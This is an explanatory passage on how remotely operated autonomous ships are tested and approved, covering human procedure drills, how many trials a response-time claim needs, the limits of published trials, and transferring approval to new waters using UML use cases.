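Software tests can't show whether people follow a procedure. If a company forbids operators to use a rudder control that still works at their desks, the software will correctly turn the rudder whenever an operator breaks the rule. At Nogales, the pilot skipped the checklist that made switching consoles safe. A test of the console switch alone might well have passed, since control did move to the second console.

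To test a procedure, a company has to put people in situations where they might break it. It could show an operator a net that is missing from the ship's plan, and record whether and when the operator calls the captain. The operator shouldn't know in advance what the test is about. In another scenario, the captain could leave the call unanswered, to test whether the operator calls a deputy, stops the ship or tries to steer it.

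Technical limits also need to be tested with people. When the ship refuses a command, the operator may understand why and call for help, or may keep pressing the same button. The second response puts the ship in more danger, even though the software works correctly in both cases.

If the ship accepts a forbidden command even once, engineers have an error to find and correct. If one operator in 50 forgets to call the captain, the company can improve the training, but it can't expect the number to fall to zero, so it has to estimate how often people fail.

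### How many trials a response-time claim needs

Suppose a company claims that at least 99% of its operators' responses meet a one-minute deadline. It runs *n* independent trials, and no response is late. If the true share were exactly 99%, the probability of this result would be 0.99ⁿ, and with a lower share it would be smaller still. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the company needs enough trials to bring this probability down to 5%:

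0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 trials without a late response. The number rises steeply for stronger claims.

| Share of responses on time | Trials needed if none is late |
|---|---|
| at least 90% | 29 |
| at least 95% | 59 |
| at least 99% | 299 |
| at least 99.9% | 2,995 |

If the company wants to allow for one late response, it needs 473 trials to support the 99% claim. It has to decide this before testing starts. If it started again after every late response, it would eventually get 299 on-time responses in a row, even with operators who were late too often.

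Even if 99% of responses are on time, a centre that gets ten calls a day would have a late response about every ten days. The trials also don't establish a true maximum response time, T_MR, because they don't show how late the remaining 1% might be.

The trials must be independent as well. If ten operators do 30 trials each, the company has 300 results, but a slow operator is likely to be slow repeatedly. Statisticians can roughly correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

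1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are. With 30 trials each and an invented ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 300 trials are equivalent to about 77 independent ones. If none is late, they support a claim of about 96% rather than 99%.

Even 299 independent trials support the claim only for conditions like those in the trials. Volunteers in a simulator are usually rested and know that something will happen within the hour. An operator on duty at four in the morning may have gone six hours without an alarm, and may be sleepy, talking to a colleague or making coffee. More simulator trials of the same kind would only make the estimate for alert volunteers more precise.

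A company could get better evidence from unannounced drills during real night shifts. At ten drills a month, reaching 299 would take two and a half years. More frequent drills would be quicker, but they would also keep operators more alert than usual. The company could also use real alarms. If three of the ten daily calls come at night, the centre collects 299 night-time responses in about 100 days. However, its log has to record when the operator was ready to act, because the time when somebody silenced the alarm is a poor substitute.

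### What the published trials tested

By this standard, the published trials of remote ship operation are small. All five participants took over safely in the handover trial by Christensen and colleagues. If they were a random sample of future operators, this result would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that at least about 55% of operators would take over safely. Even if all 32 participants in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues had succeeded, the corresponding figure would have been only about 91%. Both trials are useful for finding design problems, but they are far too small to establish a T_MR.

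Christensen and colleagues come closest to testing mode limits on the water, although their design mainly limits the automation rather than the operator. Their software may not change the voyage plan and must let the operator's joystick override it. Both limits come from the draft of IMO's *MASS Code*. Their test on the water shows that an operator can take control when the design allows it, but not that the vessel would block an operator who lacked permission.

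The published results of the other trials (MUNIN's simulator sessions and the experiments by Veitch and colleagues and by Arholm) also don't include attempts to send forbidden commands.

Approvals of systems already in service add little public evidence. The available accounts of Massterly's approvals do not include test results. Waymo has not published its tests of whether its cars refuse unsafe paths, or the number of failures. Companies could reasonably publish a matrix like the one above with their results, since it would reveal few trade secrets.

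### Approval in a new area

A ship that has passed its tests in one fjord may have to repeat much of the process before sailing in another. Rødseth and colleagues reviewed six sets of guidelines in 2021, from the Norwegian Maritime Authority and five classification societies. All except Bureau Veritas's required a description of the geographical area. Arnaoot also proposes linking certification to location, starting with small vessels in controlled waters and ending with international voyages.

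Rødseth and colleagues propose approving a ship for types of situation instead of places. They describe its operational envelope in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for designing software. Each of the six types of situation in their Norwegian example, such as transit in sheltered water, is a UML use case, which describes an operation, the people and systems involved, and the conditions under which it takes place. The conditions can include water depth below the hull, traffic density and wave height, but not which fjord the ship is in.

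To move the ship, the company writes use cases for the new area and compares their conditions with the approved ones. The new area is covered if every new use case fits inside an approved one:

for every j there is an i such that U₂ⱼ ⊆ U₁ᵢ

U₁ᵢ stands for the conditions of an approved use case and U₂ⱼ for those of a new one.

Suppose the ship has approval for sheltered transit with waves up to 2 metres, at least 3 metres of water below the hull and at most five other ships nearby. A new fjord would pass if it had waves up to 1.5 metres, at least 4 metres of water below the hull and at most three other ships. A fjord with up to eight other ships would fail. But if the ship also has approval for dense traffic with six to ten ships, in which an operator takes control, the company can split the new use case in two, so that the automation navigates with up to five ships nearby and an operator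 navigates with six or more.

The division of control carries over with the approval, so an operator who had to be in control in dense traffic in the old fjord has to be in the new one too. The evidence on response times doesn't transfer as easily. If a different control centre takes over the ship, its operators may respond more slowly, so the company has to run new trials or show that the old ones still apply.

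The comparison also covers only the conditions on the list. If nobody fished with nets in the old fjord, the list may omit nets across the channel, and the new fjord could pass even though the ship can't detect them. Rødseth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still working on how to ensure that an envelope is complete. Before approving a move, a flag state could ask local pilots and fishers what is unusual about the area. It should also have the company repeat the lost-communication tests there, since the new fjord may have gaps in radio coverage that the old one didn't.
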